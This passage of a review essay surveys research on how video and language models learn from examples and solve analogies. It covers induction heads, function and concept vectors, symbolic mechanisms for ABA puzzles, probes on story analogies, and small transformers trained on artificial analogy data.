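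However, the developers trained both systems on matched pairs of human and robot videos. *Demo-ICL* (2026) likewise uses two stages of special training to teach a model to learn from demonstration videos. These systems show that researchers can teach a model to use an example video, but not that the skill arises from predicting ordinary video, as the original claim requires. Breslow and colleagues raised the same objection to small models trained on lists of regression problems.

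Adding a demonstration does not always help. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a single demonstration brought no overall improvement when a language model controlled a robot directly. A robot may make hundreds of decisions during a task, so the paper argues that the system also has to choose which part of the demonstration to use at each point.

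### Visual evidence without language

Wiedemer and colleagues' analogy scores come from single attempts, so choosing the best of several videos can't explain Veo 3's success with colour and size. The influence of language is harder to rule out. Even without a rewriter, a video model may have learned categories such as "red" and "larger" from the captions in its training data. *IMProv* (2023) found that adding text to a visual prompt significantly improved the results, so language can help even when the prompt contains a visual example.

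Language also seems to make some relations easier to represent. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) repeated the "king − man + woman" arithmetic with pictures, using 15,455 analogies about 746 concepts and averaging several images to get each concept's position. The correct answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since a photo of Paris does not show that the city is a capital. Training on pictures alone may therefore not teach all the relations that a model can learn from text.

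The models built by Bar and Bai provide more independent evidence because they were trained without captions. They show that a model can infer a visual task from examples, without a description in words. They are weaker evidence of analogy, since the training data contained many matched pairs and most of the models' successes were on simple or familiar operations.

Chu and colleagues took the separation furthest by training new models whose only input was images of the problems. The models learned to read arithmetic questions, count dots and trace curves, and they wrote their working into successive frames. On one task that combined a calculation with colouring a region, a model with 130 million parameters solved 98% of new problems when it worked frame by frame and 29% when it had to answer in a single frame. This supports the idea that frames can serve as steps of reasoning. But the models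 were tested on the same kinds of problem they had trained on, so their success is weak evidence of what a model would learn from ordinary films and home videos.

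## What happens inside a model when it solves an analogy

A model that completes "hot is to cold as big is to" with "small" may have identified hot and cold as opposites and then found the opposite of big. Or it may have written "small" because that word often appears near "big". The answer is the same either way, so researchers also examine the model's internal activity and change it to see whether the answer changes.

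A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates that vector through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The final vector at the last token sets the probabilities for the next token.

Probes, like the one Karvonen used for chess, can find information that the model never uses, so other methods are needed to test claims about how a model reaches its answers. Ablation switches off part of the network to test whether the model depends on it. Patching copies activity from one run of the model into another to see what effect that activity has.

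### Induction heads

The simplest of these mechanisms continues a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the attention heads that do this, which it calls induction heads. If the input is "plum seven hat crow plum", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "seven", because "seven" followed "plum" earlier in the input.

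1. In an early layer, one head copies information about each word to the word after it. The vector at "seven" now records that "plum" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "plum" with these records and finds a match at "seven".
3. The head copies "seven" to the current position, which makes "seven" more probable as the next word.

The procedure works for any words, including random ones, so the model doesn't need to have seen the sequence in training. It would also help with a new name in a novel, which tends to appear many times within a stretch of text. Chan and colleagues found that this kind of clustering encourages in-context learning.

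Some induction heads also match words that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that matched words in an English sentence to their French and German translations. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", which pair a month or colour with a fruit or animal and number each combination of categories. When the model predicted the number for a new line, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. It often skipped lines that shared a word but had a different combination. This is more abstract than copying, but the head still matches categories of words, which Gentner would call attributes, rather than relations between words.

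Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this measure improved sharply at the point in training when induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form these heads, showed no jump until the researchers changed the architecture to make the heads possible. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and the evidence for more abstract induction heads is limited to a few hand-picked examples.

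### Function vectors

A model given the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small" could store the idea of "opposite" before applying it to the next word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for this stored idea and tried to move it to another input.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first records the average output of each attention head at the end of many prompts with antonym pairs. It then gives the model prompts with the example answers shuffled, so the pairs no longer show any relation. It replaces one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes. After repeating this for many tasks, it selects the heads with the largest average effect, which in GPT-J are 10 of 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

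The researchers then added the vector to the activity at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. These are average accuracies for six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

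The test included only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so the scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 53% of the time, up from 2% without the vector.

The function vector seems to trigger a calculation in later layers, since adding it near the end of the network has little effect. It does more than the word arithmetic that gives "queen" for "king − man + woman". A fixed step for antonyms would have to lead both from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" back to "hot", which is impossible unless the step is zero. The vector also doesn't just make a set of likely answers more probable. Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same 100 words as the antonym vector, but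 it produced the right antonym only 5% of the time, compared with 48% for the original.

Function vectors can sometimes be combined. In one test, GPT-J had to name the capital of the last country in a list. Researchers built a vector for this task by adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J scored 60% with the combined vector and 32% with ten ordinary examples of the task. But a similar combination for translating the last word into French scored only 6%, compared with 45% for ordinary examples.

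Function vectors cause a model to do a task it already knows, so they are good evidence of task selection but weaker evidence of relational transfer. The successful combination comes closer to showing transfer, though GPT-J already had both of the required skills.

### One relation in different formats

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* found in 2025 that the antonym vector differs considerably between open-ended pairs and multiple-choice questions. It should stay much the same if it represented the relation itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this problem using seven relations and four Llama and Qwen models, with each relation written as open-ended pairs in English, open-ended pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

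Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. By this measure, two function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Yet in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average similarity of 0.90, even when they represented different relations.

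The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each model, the 20 highest-ranked heads of one kind and the 20 highest-ranked of the other had at most four heads in common.

To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers gave the models prompts with three English antonym pairs followed by two English–French translations. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue the prompt after "salty". Without an added vector, it gave a 49% probability to the start of a French translation and only 2% to "sweet". The table shows which continuation gained the most probability when the researchers added an antonym vector.

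| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French pairs | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation. The bracket probably comes from how the researchers extracted the multiple-choice vector. They recorded activity just before the answer, where the model had to write a bracket next, so the vector may mostly represent writing the bracket.

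Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they usually had smaller effects, and almost none when the prompt contained no examples. These models therefore represent a relation fairly independently of format, but they seem to rely mainly on other heads to answer few-shot prompts. That could help explain why small changes in format affect their scores on analogies.

### Roles that any word can fill

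*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces how language models solve a simple puzzle from start to finish. The puzzle gives two examples of a rule and asks for the end of a third, as in "la ti la, bo ke bo, mu fi". The answer is "mu", because the third word repeats the first. Psychologists call this pattern ABA. In the ABB version, the third word repeats the second. Psychologists have also tested seven-month-old infants on such rules.

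Llama3-70B got 95% of these puzzles right using random words, which leaves little for it to retrieve from its training data. Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the two before it. In "la ti la", they find a match in first place and pass on that position instead of the word. The vector at the third word now represents the role A.
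2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" collect the roles of the third words and predict that A comes next.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has role A in the unfinished example, which is "mu", and copy it.

To check that the early heads represent a role, the researchers used pairs such as "la ti la" and "ti la la". The third word is "la" in both, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the early heads' output at that word from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the other rule's answer. Since the word was the same, the copied output must have carried information about its role. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off unimportant heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were off.

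This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can represent a relation separately from the words it connects. But the separation is incomplete, because the early and middle heads still carried some information about the particular words. The puzzle also depends on whether two words are the same, which is especially easy for a transformer to detect because attention works by matching tokens. A transformer can't detect relations like "successor" and "cause" by matching alone. Stevenson and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models could repeat a character in any alphabet but struggled to find the previous one in a list of symbols.

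Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar puzzle to see which data produce this mechanism. To test for it, they averaged the activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and swapped one average for the other in a new prompt. If the network relies on a general representation of the role, its answer should switch to the one the other rule gives. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which this happened.

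| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 words, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, two rules | Close to 100% |
| Any word can have either role | 98% |
| Each word always has the same role | Near 0% |

The last two rows show that different methods can produce the same answer. Both kinds of network were almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test puzzles. When each word always had the same role in training, a network could succeed by learning which were A words and which were B words. To expose this shortcut, Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. Networks trained on 100 words with fixed roles then failed, while those trained on larger vocabularies still did well.

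With small vocabularies, continuing to train long after the network had solved the task eventually raised the flip rate sharply. This is the opposite of the drift towards memorising that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, so longer training doesn't always favour the less general method.

The architecture mattered much less than the data. High flip rates also appeared in transformers without some of the features that seem suited to symbols, and even in networks without attention. The small transformers formed symbol abstraction heads, but they didn't use Llama's other two stages. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of their activity, and the rule determined which word moved into the part that controls the output. Llama's three stages are therefore one way to solve the puzzle, and other networks may solve it differently.

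### Finding a relation and applying it

Most analogies also require knowledge of the things they compare. In *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters completed analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The researchers left out any analogy whose facts the model couldn't supply. They also left out any it could complete without the first pair, since "1984 is to" alone might produce "George Orwell".

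The researchers then blocked the last token from receiving information from different parts of the prompt. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. By those layers, the vector at "Jane Austen" seems to represent both the author and her relation to *Persuasion*.

Lee and colleagues inserted the vectors into another prompt that led the model to describe their contents in words. Facts about "Jane Austen" and "1984" were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy. The relation, "author of", appeared much less often when the model had failed. The description prompt included one of the names or titles, so the model may sometimes have worked out the relation from that prompt instead of reading it from the vector. This is a reason to trust the absolute figures less than the gap between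 successes and failures.

The researchers next tried to repair failed analogies. First they replaced the opening pair with a pair from an analogy with the same relation that the model had solved. If the model still failed, they copied the vector at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves.

| Failures repaired | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
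| With a new pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By copying, out of those that remained | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By the two steps together | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

For Gemma, the new pair repaired 38.4% of failures. Copying then repaired 38.1% of the remaining failures, bringing the total repaired to about 61.9%.

A pair that had already worked repaired fewer than 40% of the failures, though it should have repaired most of them if finding the relation were the only difficulty. In many of the other cases, the relation was apparently available at "Jane Austen" but didn't reach the part of the prompt where the model needed it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model often has as much trouble applying a relation as finding it. They contrast this with people, who can usually complete an analogy easily once they know the relation.

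The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The repairs covered only three relations: author, composer and official language. For the copying step, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A pair that works in one analogy may also help less in another. Still, the result fits the letter-string experiment, in which a Gemma model changed the correct letter but often chose the wrong replacement.

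### What probes find in stories

Lee and colleagues also tested story analogies, giving the models a story, an analogous one and a distractor with similar nouns. In layers 20 to 30, a probe distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then counted how many words in two stories were each other's closest match inside the model. In one analogous pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", although the words have little in common outside the stories. The analogous story had more of these mutual matches than the distractor when a model chose correctly, but the distractor had more in most layers when it chose wrongly. This resembles the matching of parts in Gentner's theory, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the matches would change the answers.

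In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern and colleagues compared probes with models' written answers on their proverb stories and on parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. The probe or model had to rank the true matches above other candidates, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. Despite the paper's title, the story results don't show that probes can find analogies that a model fails to report.

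| Method | Stories | Latin phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on Llama models | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Written answers from small Llama models | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Written answers from GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Distance between phrases only | – | 0.98 |

For the stories, the probes did no better than the Llama models' own answers. They did much better only for the Latin phrases, and this probably has little to do with hidden knowledge of rhetoric. Parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a program that used only the distance between them did better than any probe that used only the model's activity. The probes worked on vectors from the whole sermon, which can contain information about position. For the written answers, McGovern and colleagues had shuffled the candidates to remove such clues.

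The two studies' results for stories are compatible. In Lee and colleagues' test, models with up to 14 billion parameters received both stories in one prompt and could compare them. McGovern and colleagues' Llama models had at most 8 billion parameters and processed each story separately, so they could not compare the two before the probe did. Neither study looked inside a model as capable as GPT-5.2.

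### Small transformers trained on analogies

Researchers can watch the ability to solve analogies develop by training a small network on artificial ones. Minegishi and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer facts about two groups with the same pattern of relations. Their symbols were meaningless, but Gentner's comparison between the solar system and the atom can illustrate the task. One relation would connect the sun to a planet, and the same relation would connect the nucleus to an electron. Other facts would match a planet with an electron, using a special symbol for "counterpart". The model would then have to give the counterpart of the sun.

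The network memorised the facts first. It then learned to combine two facts into a new one, and only later to find counterparts it hadn't been told about. As that last ability developed, the two groups took up matching positions in the space of vectors. With only two coordinates, for example, the network might place the sun at (0, 0), the planet at (4, 1), the nucleus at (0, 3) and the electron at (4, 4). The step from planet to electron is (0, 3), and the same step leads from the sun to the nucleus:

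(0, 0) + (0, 3) = (0, 3)

The vector for the "counterpart" symbol came to point in the same direction as this step. Attention brought information about the sun to the symbol's position, and the network added the two vectors. This is the parallelogram from the early word analogies, and the network learned it here because it helped with the task.

The network learned the analogy only when the data made the correspondence clear. Each group normally had 10 members and 90 relations between them, with labels drawn from a set of 10,000, so almost every label appeared once in each group and identified a matching pair. With only 100 possible labels, many would recur within a group, and the network failed to learn the analogy. The standard test held out about one of the ten pairs of counterparts, so a network could in principle have found the answer by elimination. The failure with 100 labels helps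 to rule this out, because the number of labels would have mattered much less if the network had used elimination.

A mild penalty on large weights helped the network learn the analogy sooner, while a strong one prevented it. Networks of medium width did better than narrower or wider ones. Deeper networks also did badly, but changing the learning rate fixed this, so some apparent effects of size may come from the training settings.

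Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs in two Gemma 2 models, which had to find counterparts using facts in the prompt. Across the later layers, the vectors for counterparts moved closer together as the correct answer became more probable. The researchers acknowledge that much of this evidence is correlational. They didn't move the vectors apart to see whether the models would fail.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied how the order of training affects a simpler kind of analogy. Suppose a model learns that a chair is for resting, that a sofa is for resting and that a sofa is furniture. It may conclude by analogy that a chair is furniture too.

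The shared fact can make the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" similar. If v<sub>chair</sub> ≈ v<sub>sofa</sub>, then any weights w that give "furniture" a high score for the sofa also do so for the chair:

w · v<sub>chair</sub> ≈ w · v<sub>sofa</sub>

The model can infer that a chair is furniture if it learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting before it learns that a sofa is furniture. If it first learns only that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, nothing yet connects the two, so it ties "furniture" to a vector that belongs to the sofa alone. Learning later that a sofa is also for resting may not transfer the category to the chair.

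| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B, facts in English | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, facts in English | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B, facts in English | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Xu and colleagues prove that the order matters in a simplified network. In their proof, however, the layer that could bring the two vectors together stays fixed during the second phase, which makes failure much more likely. The GPT-2 result is important because the model still failed even though all its weights could change in both phases.

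The effect was smaller with English facts. One likely reason is that the models had already learned in pretraining that chairs are furniture. If so, some of their correct answers also came from memory. The similar-vectors explanation was harder to confirm in the largest model, where the difference became clear only after the researchers kept just the most active fifth of the values in one part of the network.

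The same mechanism can connect a chain of facts. After training on facts in which A leads to B and B leads to C, GPT-2 connected A to C 99.7% of the time if its training also included examples in which B leads to B. It never succeeded without those examples. On this account, the extra examples make A and B similar, because both now lead to B.

Pretraining mixes most of its documents together, so it is closer to the condition where the model learned all the facts at once, and transfer worked well there. The order of the facts may matter more when developers add new ones to a finished model. The chair and the sofa share properties and look alike, so the analogy is close to literal similarity on Gentner's continuum. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can connect things that share only relations.

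### Whether in-context learning depends on analogy

Webb, Holyoak and Lu have suggested that in-context learning may depend on analogy. A few-shot prompt has the form of an analogy. If the two abilities also share machinery, few-shot prompts and other forms of analogy should rely on the same attention heads. Switching those heads off should impair both abilities while leaving unrelated ones mostly intact. Inserting activity recorded on one kind of prompt should also help the model with the other.

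*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes from ablation experiments that the heads behind function vectors drive in-context learning, and that few of them are also induction heads. Yang and colleagues found that a head's importance for predicting roles in the ABA puzzles correlated strongly (0.82) with its contribution to function vectors, but hardly at all (0.13) with its score as an induction head. They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

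The correlation of 0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues measured both quantities on the same ABA and ABB puzzles. Any head that carries the rule to the end of the prompt should score high on both. To show that other tasks use the same heads, they would need to measure function vectors on tasks such as antonyms or translation, and compare the heads involved with the ones that solve the ABA puzzles.

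Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that the sharing is partial. When they copied activity between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, the same function-vector heads again had the largest effects. Both formats therefore seem to use the same heads, even though these heads produce very different vectors for the same relation in each format. The heads that represent a relation most consistently are mostly different ones, and they have less influence on few-shot answers. If in-context learning depended on a single abstract representation of each relation, these consistent heads should also be among the most influential.

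A more direct test would combine these methods. Researchers could take a function vector for "author of" from a list of books and authors, then insert it while the model retries the analogies about Jane Austen and George Orwell that it had failed. They could also switch off the function-vector heads and see whether performance drops more on story analogies than on other reading tasks of similar difficulty. Even if both experiments succeeded, they wouldn't show which ability depends on the other. Solving a written analogy might instead be one use of a more general ability to continue patterns.
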